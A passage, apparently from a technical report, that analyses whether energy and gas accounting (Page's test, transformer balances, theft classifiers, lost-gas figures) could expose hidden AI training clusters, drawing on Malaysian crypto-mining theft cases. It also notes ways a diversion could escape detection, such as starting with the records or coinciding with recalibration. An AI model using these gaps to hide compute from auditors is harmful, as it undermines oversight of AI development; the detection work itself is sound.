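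Burr and colleagues suggest running two tests, one with a large *k* and a small *h* to detect abrupt losses and one with a small *k* and a large *h* to detect protracted losses. Avenhaus and colleagues had warned that running every available test at once would produce too many false alarms. An analyst can follow both pieces of advice by setting the two thresholds jointly to limit the combined false-alarm rate.

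Even a small systematic error can cause frequent false alarms. If the meters make the balance read 1 MW too high every day, the average daily score is a third of a standard deviation above zero, and Page's test with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 7 would raise a false alarm in roughly four years out of five.

### The standardised sequence

Consecutive balances are related because they share errors, so safeguards statisticians transform the balances before testing them. In a nuclear plant, the closing inventory of one period is the opening inventory of the next, so measuring it too high lowers one balance and raises the following one. A utility that reads some customers' meters a few days late has a similar problem. Systematic errors push all the balances in the same direction.

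*Standardised independently transformed MUF* (SITMUF) removes these relationships in four steps:

1. Work out Σ from the known errors of the instruments.
2. Predict each new balance from all the earlier ones, assuming that nothing is missing.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual balance.
4. Divide the result by its standard deviation.

Software takes the series of energy imbalances **x**, with covariance matrix Σ, finds the lower triangular matrix *C* for which *CC*ᵀ = Σ, and calculates **y** = *C*⁻¹**x**. If nobody is diverting power, the values in **y** are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The thresholds for Page's test then depend only on the number of periods, so an auditor can use the same ones for a town and a power station.

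For the 1 GW flow, the predicted balance after *n* days is the average of the earlier balances multiplied by *n*/(*n* + 9). The auditor therefore attributes half of the average gap to the meters after nine days, and 91% after 91 days. In effect, the transformation estimates the systematic error and subtracts it.

The method corrects for a steady diversion just as readily, because it treats the diversion as meter error. If someone has drawn a steady amount since the first day, the fraction that still stands out on day *i* is 9/(*i* + 8), which is all of it on day 1, half on day 10 and 8% on day 100.

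A diversion is much easier to detect if it starts after the records begin. With 100 days of clean records, an auditor who knew when the diversion started could compare the next 100 days with the earlier ones and detect about 1.4 MW, well below the 3.3 MW floor. That floor applies to a diversion present from the beginning, because only then can meter error and missing power look the same throughout the records.

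### Simulated detection rates

Avenhaus and colleagues tried these tests on a simulated plant that extracted 10 tonnes of plutonium a year. They closed the balance every five working days for 60 periods, or a year and a half. The standard deviation was 4 kg for one period but 154 kg for all 60 together, because nobody recalibrated the instruments and their systematic errors accumulated. A test on the overall balance would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss only if the loss were at least about 508 kg, or 63 significant quantities.

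They then simulated losses in nine patterns and counted how often each test raised an alarm, with the total false alarm rate fixed at 5%. These are the results for five of the patterns, with 30 kg missing in total:

| When the 30 kg was lost | Running total (CUMUF) | Each transformed balance tested separately | Page's test on transformed balances | Best possible, if the pattern were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
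| Steadily, periods 1–40 | 8% | 13% | 76% | 97% |
| Steadily, periods 11–50 | 5% | 10% | 55% | 92% |
| Steadily, periods 21–60 | 5% | 12% | 89% | 97% |
| Two bursts of six periods | 6% | 75% | 96% | over 99% |
| Every fifth period, 11–46 | 5% | 20% | 49% | over 99% |

The running total's detection rate was barely higher than its false alarm rate. Among the practical tests, Page's test on the transformed balances did best in all nine patterns. With 50 kg missing, it caught at least 94% of losses in each pattern. Cipiti, McDaniel and Burr (2014), in *Incorporation of Page's Test in the Separation and Safeguards Performance Model*, also describe the test as effective against both abrupt and protracted losses.

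These results are consistent with Avenhaus and Jaech, even though a combination of short balances detected losses that did not show up in the total, because every simulated loss began or ended partway through the 60 periods or was intermittent. The tests on transformed balances were two-sided, so they could also detect the drop when a loss stopped, which is probably how they found so many of the losses that began in period 1. If the same 50 kg had disappeared evenly over all 60 periods, the overall balance would have detected the loss only about 9% of the time, and with these errors no other test could have done noticeably better.

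The simulations also assume normal errors, a correct Σ and honest data from the operator. An auditor who misjudges the meters' systematic errors will make wrong predictions in step 2. Burr and colleagues list robustness to such mistakes among the criteria for choosing a test. They caution that the transformed sequence does not always detect losses better than the original, because its advantage depends on the loss pattern, which nobody knows in advance.

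### What recalibration changes

Recalibrating a meter replaces its systematic error with a new one. If the new error is independent of the old, the errors begin to average out. In the simulated plant, recalibrating after every five-day period would have cut the standard deviation of the overall balance over 60 periods from 154 kg to 21 kg, and the detectable loss from 508 kg to 68 kg.

For the 1 GW flow, recalibrating every 30 days would lower the minimum detectable diversion from 3.4 to 2.0 MW over 100 days, and from 3.3 to 1.1 MW over a year. The chance of detecting the slow version of the 10²⁵ run, which draws 1 MW for a year, would rise from about one in four to more than nine in ten.

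Few utilities would do this. The British contract rules let a meter run for ten years between calibrations, and recalibrating the current and voltage transformers on a high-voltage line means taking equipment out of service. The benefit also depends on the new errors being independent. If the laboratory's own reference standard were wrong by 0.05%, every recalibration would carry the same 0.5 MW error, and the yearly figure would be 2.0 MW instead of 1.1 MW.

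Recalibration also makes a late diversion harder to see in the record. If the old and new errors each have a standard deviation of 1 MW, the balance will typically jump by about 1.4 MW on the day of the change, even without a diversion. Someone who switched on 1,000 hidden H100s that day would add 1.3 MW, which the auditor could easily attribute to the recalibration. Running the old and new instruments side by side for a few weeks would help, because the auditor could measure the difference between them and attribute only that much of the jump to the meters.

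## Finding theft among many customers

After an alarm on the town's energy balance, the utility knows that power is going missing, but any of its 15,000 customers could be taking it. Utilities have faced this problem for as long as they have sold electricity. They estimate how much the whole network is losing to theft, look for where the loss is concentrated, and then choose which customers to inspect.

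### Estimating theft by subtraction

Utilities usually estimate non-technical losses from the top down, by subtracting the technical losses their engineers have calculated from total losses. In the town, this leaves 280 MWh a month, or 0.8% of supply.

That 0.8% includes all the error in the calculation. The engineers know the technical losses only to within a tenth, and the town's σ is about 190 MWh, so the true figure could easily be zero or twice the estimate.

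Even an exact figure would combine theft with lawful use that nobody recorded properly and errors in the estimates for unmetered supplies. Banerjee, Mitra and Roy Chowdhury (2026), in *EnThM*, consider the last two partly unavoidable.

Subtraction reveals widespread theft more clearly where losses are high. Suppose a town of the same size loses 18% of its supply, and its engineers put technical losses at 9%, again to within a tenth. Non-technical losses are then 3,240 MWh a month, with a σ of about 340 MWh, so theft is clearly widespread. But the minimum detectable diversion rises from about 0.9 to 1.6 MW. The auditor also already expects 4.5 MW to go missing, so a new hidden cluster could be mistaken for more of the existing theft.

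Real loss rates span roughly this range. The EIA puts average losses in the United States at about 5%. Pakistan's electricity regulator, NEPRA, reported that the country's distribution companies lost about 18% in the 2023–24 financial year, when it allowed them to charge customers for losses of less than 12%. The difference is only a rough guide to theft, because the allowance is a target as well as an estimate of technical losses. Oguntola, AbdulQoyum and colleagues (2026) say in *Spatio-Temporal Grid Intelligence* that losses in Nigeria, India and Pakistan frequently run from 20% to 40% of generation. NEPRA's national average is below that range, though some of Pakistan's companies lose much more than the average.

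Worldwide totals are even less reliable. They must add up national subtractions like the town's, many of them made with worse data. Many papers cite an estimate that theft and other non-technical losses cost utilities $96 billion a year. Northeast Group, a Washington consultancy, announced this figure in 2017 to publicise a study it was selling on the market for theft-detection products. The announcement did not explain the calculation in enough detail for anyone to check it. At 10 cents per kWh, $96 billion would buy 960 billion kWh, an average of 110,000 MW over the year.

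### Balancing each transformer

To find where the power is going, a utility can put a meter on each neighbourhood transformer and compare its reading with the sum of the readings from the customers' smart meters. Smart meters send readings every hour or more often, so the utility can total them over the same period.

The town has 2,000 small transformers, each supplying seven or eight customers with an average of 25 kW, or 18,000 kWh a month. Suppose the transformer's meter is accurate to 0.5%, the customers' meters have the errors assumed earlier, and the wires from the transformer to the houses lose 1%, a loss the engineers know to within a fifth of its value. Then σ is about 120 kWh a month, and the minimum detectable diversion is about 400 kWh a month, or a steady 0.6 kW. Raising the threshold to allow for 2,000 simultaneous tests increases this minimum to about 1 kW, still less than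 one H100 server slot needs. The town-wide balance could not detect a diversion smaller than 0.9 MW.

Most of that improvement comes from the smaller flow. A half-percent error is 250 kW on the town's supply but only 125 W on one transformer's.

Bad records limit this method more than bad meters. The utility has to know which customers each transformer serves, and after decades of repairs and rewiring its maps are often wrong. If it has assigned a customer with the town's average use of 2,270 kWh a month to the wrong transformer, one transformer's balance will show a loss of more than 18σ and the other's will show an equal gain. An auditor can find such mistakes by looking for matching pairs, but has to correct them before treating small gaps as evidence of theft.

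Transformer meters also can't measure power taken upstream of them. A cluster drawing 3.8 MW would overload any transformer of this size many times over, so its owner would need a separate connection at higher voltage. That connection would appear in the utility's records unless someone made it secretly.

Malaysia's government credits transformer meters and smart meters with raising the number of theft cases found from 379 in 2021 to 1,900 in 2025, according to Malay Mail's *Surge in power theft cases reflects better tech, not more crime* (2026). The 5,133 cases found over those five years involved losses of 41 million ringgit. That is an average of about 8,000 ringgit per case, or roughly $1,900, enough to pay for a steady 2 kW for a year. These systems therefore seem able to find thefts as small as the transformer calculation suggests.

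Fadillah Yusof, the deputy prime minister, told parliament that the increase came from better detection. That is plausible, since the utility was installing the meters throughout the period and had 5.56 million in place by 2025. But the figures give neither a false alarm probability nor a detection probability, because they don't include the number of false alarms and nobody knows how many thieves the systems missed.

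### Classifiers trained on load curves

A utility without transformer meters can still look for suspicious patterns in its customers' own readings. The usual tool is a classifier. The utility gives this program past load curves, which record each customer's consumption over time, and labels the customers it caught stealing. The program learns which patterns go with the label and then gives every other customer a theft score.

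In 2018, Zheng and colleagues published the most widely used public dataset for detecting electricity theft, which comes from the State Grid Corporation of China. It covers the daily consumption of 42,372 customers over 1,035 days and labels 3,615 of them (8.5%) as theft cases. The team also trained a neural network on the data. According to Banerjee and colleagues, one part of the network detected the regular repetition typical of honest use, and another picked up broader features of each record.

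The labels make classifiers look better than they are. They mark only the thieves State Grid identified, so any it missed count as honest in both training and scoring. A high score therefore shows agreement with the company's past findings. Each label also covers a customer's entire record, without dates for the start or end of the theft. A classifier could score well by recognising what happened after inspectors arrived, such as a sudden return to normal consumption, which would not help a utility find thieves it has yet to catch.

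Examples of real theft are scarce, so many researchers simulate them. They take an honest customer's readings and multiply them by a fraction, set some hours to zero, or replace every reading with the average. Detecting changes made by a formula the researchers wrote themselves is much easier than detecting an unknown person's tampering. Other researchers create extra examples by blending the records of real thieves. If they do this before setting aside customers for the test, near-copies of the same thief can end up in both the training and test data.

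The classifier by Oguntola and colleagues illustrates several of these problems. It combines a program that scores unusual sequences in time, a program that links related records, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many simple decision rules. Its precision, the share of flagged records that really are theft, was 0.55, so nearly half its alarms were false. Its recall, or detection probability, is the share of thefts that it flags. This was 0.50, so it missed half the thefts.

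The combination's overall accuracy was 93.7%, only slightly above the 93.0% that a program would have scored by labeling no records as theft, because only 1,374 of the 19,584 test records carried a theft label. The random forest on its own did far better than the combination, with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.75.

The test data are also poorly suited to testing whether the system can find thieves. The records describe electricity consumption in whole American states, and Oguntola and colleagues do not explain how they decided which of them were theft. The most useful input was a "grid imbalance index", which compares consumption with what temperature and past consumption would predict. It includes no measurement of supply, so it isn't an energy balance. If the labels came from a rule based on similar quantities, the random forest may have relearned that rule. The results also contradict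 each other. One table gives the combined system an F1 score (an average of precision and recall) of 0.53, while the comparison with rival methods gives it 0.85.

Banerjee and colleagues propose a simpler method that needs no training. Each building checks its homes' readings, each neighbourhood checks its buildings, and the control centre checks the neighbourhoods. At every level, software compares the electric current with its average over a recent window and over the same window a year earlier, which allows for the seasons. They report high accuracy on benchmark consumption data, but no results from a working utility. They chose software partly because installing a second set of meters would cost too much.

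Methods that rely on a customer's history are of little use against someone who starts stealing on the day they move in. A tenant who rents an empty shop and bypasses the meter has no earlier consumption to compare, and the meter may record only the small, steady load of a shop with its lights on.

### Why most flagged customers are honest

A classifier could be much better than these and still accuse mostly honest people. Suppose a utility has a million customers, 1% of whom steal power, and a classifier that flags 90% of thieves and only 5% of honest customers:

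| | Customers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Honest customers | 990,000 | 49,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 58,500 |

Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flagged customers, about 15%, are thieves. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Honest customers are so numerous that the small fraction flagged by mistake outnumbers the flagged thieves, even when almost all thieves are flagged.

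If half the customers in a test are thieves, 95% of those the same classifier flags would be thieves. If 8.5% are thieves, as in the State Grid data, the figure falls to 63%. The precision in a published test is therefore a poor guide to a utility's results unless thieves are as common in the test as among its customers. Oguntola and colleagues report a precision of 55% on data with 7% thefts. At 1%, the same detection and false alarm rates would give a precision of 14%.

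Hidden computing is much rarer than ordinary theft. If ten of the million customers were running secret clusters, the classifier would flag nine of them along with about 50,000 others, so roughly one in 5,600 inspections would find a cluster.

Combining the classifier with transformer balances makes its flags much more reliable. Suppose the transformer meters have shown that one of the seven or eight customers on a transformer is stealing. The share of thieves in that group is about 13% instead of 1%, and a customer the classifier flags has a 73% chance of being the thief. The group is small enough that the utility could visit every customer in it instead.

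### Stolen power for cryptocurrency mining in Malaysia

The closest precedent for stolen power feeding hidden computers is cryptocurrency mining in Malaysia. Miners compete for bitcoins by running racks of specialised machines day and night to solve arithmetic puzzles, and electricity is their main running cost. Mining is legal in Malaysia for operators who buy their power properly and pay taxes, but stealing electricity can make an unprofitable operation profitable.

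Most of the thieves tamper with the meter or run a cable around it. In 2019 Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), raided 33 premises around the city of Kuantan, where it said Bitcoin mining had gone on for six months. One drew 1,500 amperes while its meter showed 3, so its monthly bill was 219 ringgit instead of 108,000, according to Free Malaysia Today's *TNB loses RM3.2 million to Bitcoin miners in Kuantan* (2019). If 1,500 amperes was the total at 240 volts, the load was about 360 kW, enough for some 280 H100s.

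That was a large site. According to a TNB manager cited in *5,278 crypto-related electricity theft cases detected from 2018* (Sinnappan, 2021), the average illegal mine had about 90 machines, each using 32 kWh a day. That works out to 1.3 kW per machine, the same as the server power for an H100, so the average site used 120 kW, as much as about 90 H100s.

The number of cases rose quickly. Dzafri's *Illegal bitcoin mining resulted in the loss of more than RM2.3 billion* (2022) gives the energy minister's counts to 2021. The Star's *Power theft soars 300% as illegal mining booms* (2025) gives TNB's figure for 2024 and the five-year average used to estimate 2022 and 2023. The 2025 count is from The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025).

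| Year | Mining-related theft cases |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 610 |
| 2019 | 1,043 |
| 2020 | 2,465 |
| 2021 | 3,091 |
| 2022 and 2023 | about 1,800 a year |
| 2024 | 2,397 |
| 2025, to early October | about 3,000 |

Other reports misstate these numbers. Sinnappan gives 1,160 cases for 2018 and 610 for the first half of 2021. These figures are probably swapped, because the same article says miners accounted for 2.68% of 23,796 tampering cases in 2018, or about 640. Free Malaysia Today's *TNB proposes special tariff for bitcoin miners* (2022) gives 7,209 cases for a single year, but that is the total for 2018 through 2021.

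The best figure for the overall loss is in the energy ministry's written reply to parliament, which Malay Mail (2025) reported. Between 2020 and August 2025, TNB found 13,827 premises using electricity illegally for mining, at a cost of 4.57 billion ringgit, about $1.1 billion. The Star's *Power theft from crypto mining cost TNB RM5.14bil since 2020* (2025), published later in November 2025, gives a higher total of 5.14 billion ringgit and 14,489 premises, but describes the theft as "mostly" linked to mining. The Sun Malaysia's *TNB suffers RM5.14 billion in losses from power theft* says that officials had inspected the 14,489 premises, so they may not have found theft at all of them.

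The bill in Kuantan works out to about 0.42 ringgit per kWh. At 0.42 to 0.50 ringgit per kWh, 4.57 billion ringgit corresponds to 9 to 11 billion kWh, or an average of about 180 to 220 MW over the 68 months. That much power would run 140,000 to 170,000 H100s. The deputy energy minister's more recent estimate, in Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026), works out to slightly less, 160 to 190 MW.

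The total leaves out undiscovered sites, but TNB may also overestimate what individual sites took. Malaysiakini's *Rumah jadi lombong Bitcoin, pemilik buntu dituntut RM100,000* describes a landlord near Kuantan who had let a house for about six months before TNB sent him a claim for more than 500,000 ringgit. After a meeting, TNB reduced it to 100,000. The lower figure is about 17,000 ringgit a month, the same as the average for two houses that inspectors raided in Kuantan in May 2026. The original claim would have required a load of well over 200 kW in one house.

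### How long the mines ran and who noticed

Individual sites lasted from weeks to years. In July 2026 police in Johor state found 71 machines that had been running in four rented premises for about a month, according to Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026). Another Kuantan landlord had rented out her house for two years without suspecting anything, but nobody has established when the theft there began.

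TNB's loss figures average about 330,000 ringgit per site, the value of the electricity a 120 kW site would use in eight or nine months at 0.42 to 0.50 ringgit per kWh. But many sites may be smaller. ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) reports 75,578 machines seized in 3,049 raids from 2022 to May 2026, an average of about 25 per raid. A site with 25 machines of the same type would have needed more than two years to cause that loss. Newer machines draw more power, so they would take less time.

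The longest-running operation with a published size was a syndicate that had mines in 998 premises. It operated from 2018 until early 2022, when TNB, the police and the anti-corruption agency broke it up and arrested 18 people. If all its sites were of average size and ran at once, it was drawing about 120 MW, more than 30 times what a 100-day training run of 10²⁵ operations would need. Free Malaysia Today reports that the syndicate is believed to have bribed TNB staff to ignore the tampering. If so, the utility's own records would be little help to an auditor. The article also puts the loss at 2.3 billion ringgit, but that seems to be the national total for 2018 to 2021, since the minister had given the same figure for all the cases a few weeks earlier.

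Published accounts of how investigators found the mines mostly describe physical signs. Police fly drones over rows of shops to look for unexpected heat, and carry sensors that pick up irregular power use. Neighbours have complained about strange birdsong, which turned out to be recordings miners played to cover the noise of their machines. Overloaded wiring also caused fires and sudden outages. The miners responded by fitting heat shields and moving frequently between empty shops and abandoned houses. In none of these accounts did a national energy balance reveal a mine, and it would have been unlikely to reveal any single one. The minimum detectable diversion was 189 MW for the earlier 10 GW network, and Malaysia's grid is larger. All the mines together were therefore near the limit of what a national balance could detect, and a single 120 kW site was about 1,600 times too small.

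A hidden AI project would be harder to spread out than these mines, but it would also be less likely to steal power, so a search for theft could miss it. Mining machines work independently, so a syndicate can scatter them among hundreds of houses, whereas chips training one model have to exchange data constantly and work best in one building. A single 3.8 MW site would be much easier to notice than 30 small ones. Miners steal power to save money, but an H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars and uses only around $1,000 of electricity a year. Its owner has little reason to risk the chip by tampering with a meter, and would more likely pay the bill and lie about what the power was for.

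Some illegal miners in Iran already do something similar. Tabnak's *رمزارزها، برق ایران را استخراج میکنند؟* reports that inspectors have repeatedly found mining machines in factories, farms and workshops, running on cheap power that the state supplies for other purposes. When this power is metered, it leaves no gap in the energy balance, so the government checks whether factories use their supply as their licences require.

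Iranian officials disagree on how much power illegal miners use. One member of parliament put it at 3,750 MW and another, in Mehr News' *پاداش گزارش ماینر غیرمجاز افزایش یافت*, at about 2,000 MW. The difference could power more than a million H100s. The higher estimate came with a count of 13,000 illegal mining farms, but Tabnak points out that nobody has explained whether this is the number found so far, the number now operating, or an estimate of the whole illegal network.

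## Auditing the fuel supply: lost and unaccounted-for gas

A company that burns gas in its own generator takes nothing from the grid, so its power does not appear in an electricity balance. The gas still has to reach the generator, usually through a pipe that another company meters. Gas companies compare what enters their pipes with what leaves them, and some of the results are public in the United States and Great Britain. An auditor looking for a hidden generator could start with those results.

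### Where the gap comes from

Lost and unaccounted-for gas is what remains after a company subtracts the gas it can explain from the gas it took in. American distribution companies, which run the local pipes that serve homes and businesses, report it every year to the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the federal pipeline safety regulator. Catalyst Cooperative documents the formula:

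unaccounted-for share = (gas purchased + gas produced − *E*) / *E*

Here *E* is the explained gas, meaning customers' use, the company's own use and "appropriate adjustments". According to PHMSA's *Report on lost and unaccounted for natural gas metrics* (2017), companies estimate known losses, such as gas lost through leaks or during repairs, and count them as consumption.

Undetected leaks are an obvious cause of the remaining gap. Measurement error is another, because a cubic foot holds more gas when the gas is cold or under pressure. The industry corrects all volumes to 60°F and a standard pressure of 14.73 pounds per square inch. Large meters make the correction from temperature and pressure readings, but some household meters don't correct for temperature. At 50°F, such a meter passes about 2% more gas than it records. The correction for household meters also uses a fixed pressure, so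 if the regulator in front of the meter lets the pressure rise by 0.1 pounds per square inch, the meter fails to record another 0.7%.

Timing also causes errors. A company can read its supply meters on the last day of the year, but it reads its customers' meters on different days. If the average customer's last reading is two weeks old, the balance includes two weeks of supply without the matching use. The same error at the start of the year cancels this only if the weather was similar. If the last two weeks of December account for 8% of a year's gas in a cold winter and 6% in a mild one, the annual figure for unaccounted-for gas can change by two percentage points even when nothing has leaked.

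Pipes also store gas, so the gas balance needs the inventory terms that dropped out of the electricity balance. Operators raise the pressure before cold weather, which adds gas that the supply meters have counted but customers' meters have not. PHMSA ends its reporting year on 30 June, when demand is low, to reduce both problems.

Theft also adds to unaccounted-for gas. PHMSA's report to Congress attributes all unaccounted-for gas to measurement error and unknown leaks, without mentioning theft. According to the report, it is impossible to know how much comes from each. Two companies with the same amount of unaccounted-for gas could therefore be leaking very different amounts.

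### Negative losses

Some companies report delivering more gas than they received, which a report on gas leaks from Senator Markey's office called physically impossible in a closed system. As in the electricity accounts, a negative figure for lost gas only means that the errors were larger than the true loss. According to PHMSA, a company with a negative figure has probably overcorrected for temperature and pressure or overestimated its known losses.

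An auditor can estimate the size of the errors from how often negative figures appear. A company that loses 0.5% of its gas, and whose errors have a σ of 1%, would report a negative loss in about 31% of years.

PHMSA used to discard this information by telling companies to report negative losses as zero. For the company above, that rule would raise the average reported loss from 0.5% to 0.7% and make its errors look smaller than they are. Catalyst Cooperative notes that the data from 2010 to 2017 contain no negative values and links this to a different denominator that PHMSA used at the time. The instruction to report zero is a better explanation, because changing the denominator can't change the sign of a fraction.

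### American losses and the caps on them

Lost and unaccounted-for gas averaged 2.1% of consumption across operators in 2020, according to PHMSA. PHMSA's form asks for a percentage and no volumes, so it can't be used to calculate how much gas is missing or to weight companies by size. Some operators report negative values, so the average is also a poor guide to any one company.

The Energy Information Administration (EIA) collects data on gas volumes, but it combines all the pipelines that a company operates in a state, so its figures don't isolate a city's distribution system. EIA separates known losses from unaccounted-for gas, which may include both unrecorded losses and accounting differences. In 2019, known losses were 140 billion cubic feet and unaccounted-for gas was 220 billion. If all the unaccounted-for gas had fueled generators that were 40% efficient, they would have produced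 about 3,000 MW, enough for more than two million H100s.

Customers usually pay for the missing gas. Costello (2014) points out in *Lost and unaccounted-for gas* that they effectively buy more than they consume. Most states let gas companies recover the full cost of this gas, which leaves the companies little reason to look for it. Senator Markey's office estimated that Massachusetts companies billed their customers between $640 million and $1.5 billion for unaccounted-for gas from 2000 to 2011, while replacing less than 4% of their leak-prone pipes a year.

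In Texas, a distribution company can't charge customers for losses above 5% of the gas it meters in, and a transmission company can't charge for losses above 3%, unless the regulator grants an exception, according to IEA's *(Texas) Administrative Code Section 7.5525. Lost and Unaccounted for Gas*. The state presumes that all unaccounted-for gas is lost, the opposite of PHMSA's position. Pennsylvania's regulator has also proposed a cap, which Law360's *Pa. Utility Regulation Would Cap Collection For Lost Gas* describes as one of the first in the country.

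A 5% cap puts no pressure on a company near the 2.1% average. If that company supplied 100 million cubic feet a day, it could lose another 2.9 million a day, enough to fuel a 15 MW generator, before its shareholders paid for any of it. New York's approach, which ties recovery to a company's own past losses, gives even a company with low losses a reason to investigate an increase. Either kind of cap also rewards a company for reporting smaller losses, which it can do more cheaply by overestimating known losses than by repairing pipes.

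### Unidentified gas in Great Britain

Great Britain has calculated a daily version of the same gap since June 2017 and calls it unidentified gas. *Strand 2 Unidentified Gas Analysis* (2026) gives the formula for each of the country's 13 distribution zones:

unidentified gas = gas entering the zone − (shrinkage + daily-metered use + estimated use by everyone else)

Shrinkage is the pipe owner's estimate of leaks and other losses from the network, including theft from the mains. Large sites have meters that report daily. For other sites, a model estimates each day's use from expected annual consumption, seasonal patterns and the weather. In the zone around north London, these estimates cover about 90% of the gas.

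Errors in the model therefore become part of the gap. In the gas year from October 2024 to September 2025, unidentified gas averaged 3.13% of daily supply, with a standard deviation of 4.55% that rose to 6.07% in spring, the most erratic season. The *Unidentified Gas (UIG) Update* (2025) from Xoserve, the company that runs the central data systems, attributes a run of strongly negative days in April largely to warm weather. Households probably turned off their heating earlier than usual while the model was still allocating gas to them.

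Individual zones varied even more. The figure for North Wales was −22.54% on 9 April 2025. The highest figure of the year was +23.81%, in the north of England on 17 May, which the analysis attributes to a gas escape. So a large enough physical loss can show up in the daily balance.

Britain uses roughly 470 TWh of gas a year by these accounts, an average of 53,000 MW. With a σ of 4.55%, the minimum detectable diversion in one day's national balance would be about 8,000 MW of gas. That much gas could generate 3,200 MW of electricity, so the daily balance is too crude to find any hidden data centre.

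The figures improve as meter readings replace the model's estimates. This could take up to four years before new rules in April 2026 shortened the limit to about two. The corrected figures for the first five gas years, as they stood in early 2024, were 3.81%, 2.19%, 2.69%, 2.90% and 2.50% of the gas supplied. Their standard deviation is about 0.6 percentage points, which would make a change of 2% detectable in a year. That much gas would supply generators producing about 430 MW, slightly more than a 100-day run of 10²⁷ operations would need. Leaving out the unusually high first year halves this to about 210 MW, so five values are too few to determine how small a change could be detected.

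### Faulty supply meters

A single meter can distort these accounts for a long time. The meter at Aberdeen measures gas passing from the national pipelines into the Scottish network. It calculates the flow from the pressure the gas loses as it squeezes through an orifice plate, a metal disc with a hole in it. On 21 July 2009, someone changed the plate and did not lower the new one fully into the pipe. Some gas slipped past the plate, so the meter recorded too little flow.

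The error lasted until 10 August 2010. GL Noble Denton (2013), an engineering consultancy, calculated that the meter had missed 1,617 GWh. That is an average of 175 MW of gas over 385 days, which could have generated 70 MW of electricity, enough to run about 54,000 H100s.

A smaller fault at Horndon, on the network serving north London, ran from September 2008 to July 2010. Kirkman reported that a loose connection made the gas appear warmer than it was, so the meter under-recorded the gas by 160.53 GWh. The error averaged 10 MW of gas, enough to generate 4 MW of electricity. A 100-day training run of 10²⁵ operations needs 3.8 MW, so the gas used to power one could be less than the gas this fault left unrecorded.

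Both faults understated supply, which narrows the gap and could hide a diversion of the same size. An auditor who investigates only large positive gaps would have no reason to look for such faults.

A single fault can also cause errors in many meters. National Grid's *LDZ Offtake Meter Orifice Plate Error* (2009) traced a possible error in a batch of orifice plates to one device used to recalibrate them. The company did not know about the problem until an audit in July 2009.

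### Finding theft or sharing its cost

Britain appoints an independent body, the Allocation of Unidentified Gas Expert (AUGE), to decide how gas suppliers should share the cost of unidentified gas. It adds up estimates for each cause and gives each type of customer a weighting based on how much unidentified gas that type probably creates. For 2025–26, small businesses whose meters send infrequent readings have a weighting of 441, against about 5 for the largest daily-metered sites, so their suppliers pay more than 80 times as much for unidentified gas per unit supplied.

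AUGE's *Final Allocation of Unidentified Gas Statement* (2024) attributes 6,362 of the 7,761 GWh of unidentified gas expected in 2024–25, or 82%, to theft. It attributes another 997 GWh to assumptions about the temperature at customers' meters and 323 GWh to assumptions about pressure. Leaks account for only 21 GWh, lost from networks run by independent pipeline companies, because the formula already subtracts most leakage as part of shrinkage.

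AUGE assumes that 1.48% of all gas consumed is stolen. It based this figure largely on estimates for electricity, supported by studies of water companies and shops. It expects suppliers to detect and correct only 111 GWh of theft, less than 2% of the assumed total. The company that runs the retail energy market's rulebook commissioned a separate model, which put theft at no more than 1,281 GWh. AUGE was not persuaded that this estimate was better or worse than its own, and noted that adopting it would leave about three-quarters of the gap unexplained.

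For 2023–24, AUGE could explain about 8.5 of an expected 11.7 TWh. It decided not to allocate the other 3.2 TWh to any cause because it had no robust way of doing so. That much gas would fuel about 146 MW of generation.

Incentives make detection harder. A supplier that finds a theft has to pay for the stolen gas, whereas all suppliers share the cost of undetected theft. The industry's reward scheme counts cases instead of the amount of gas, which encourages investigators to pursue small thefts that they can find from a desk. A hidden generator would count as one case, however much gas it burned.

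Ofgem, the energy regulator, includes an allowance for unidentified gas in its limit on standard tariffs, so the cost eventually reaches household bills. Its *Energy price cap* (2025) raised that allowance from 1.88% to 3.17% of certain gas costs, adding about £5.40 a year to a gas customer's bill. The old allowance came from a forecast that AUGE designed to divide the cost rather than measure it. Ofgem's *Energy price cap* (2026) keeps the replacement method until a permanent one is ready, probably in April 2027.

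In April 2026 the regulator also rejected a proposal to appoint an independent expert on shrinkage. According to Ofgem's *Uniform Network Code (UNC) 0843* (2026), the proposal aimed to make shrinkage figures more accurate and move some costs out of unidentified gas.

British accounting is therefore much better at allocating the cost of unaccounted-for gas than at identifying who caused the loss. Elsewhere, GTI Energy's *Unaccounted for Gas (UAF) Estimates in the Distribution System* (2026) examined records from two utility areas and sorted the causes into five groups, including measurement, accounting and leakage. If a company can estimate each group separately, less gas is left unexplained and theft is harder to hide.

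### Fuel for a hidden generator

A 10 MW generator can power about 7,700 H100s. If it converts 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity, it needs 25 MW of gas. Pipeline gas contains about 0.3 kWh per cubic foot, so the generator burns nearly 2 million cubic feet a day.

| System | Flow (million cubic feet a day) | Generator's share | Loss for comparison (million cubic feet a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
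| Invented city utility | 100 | 2% | 2.1, at the 2020 average rate |
| Invented interstate pipeline | 2,000 | 0.1% | 60, at Texas's 3% transmission limit |
| All US gas consumption, 2024 | 90,400 | 0.002% | 600 unaccounted for in 2019 |

The national consumption figure is from the Pennsylvania PUC's *Gas Outlook Report* (2025).

If the generator's owner stole the gas, the city utility's reported loss would roughly double. If the utility's annual figure varies as much as Britain's corrected one, with a σ of 0.6% of supply, a test of the annual balance would have about a 94% chance of detecting the generator after a full year. A 100-day run of 10²⁵ operations would add only 0.2% of supply to the year's gap and would raise an alarm about one time in ten.

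Summer is the best season to look for diverted gas, because chips use as much power in July as in January but homes use far less heat. If the city's flow falls to 40 million cubic feet on a July day, the generator's share rises to 5%. Britain's daily figures also varied least in summer, with a standard deviation of 2.78%, but the minimum detectable diversion in one day was still about 9%.

On the interstate pipeline, detecting the generator would require a σ of about 0.03%, nearly seven times smaller than that of the supply metering on the 1 GW campus. The generator would be undetectable in the national balance.

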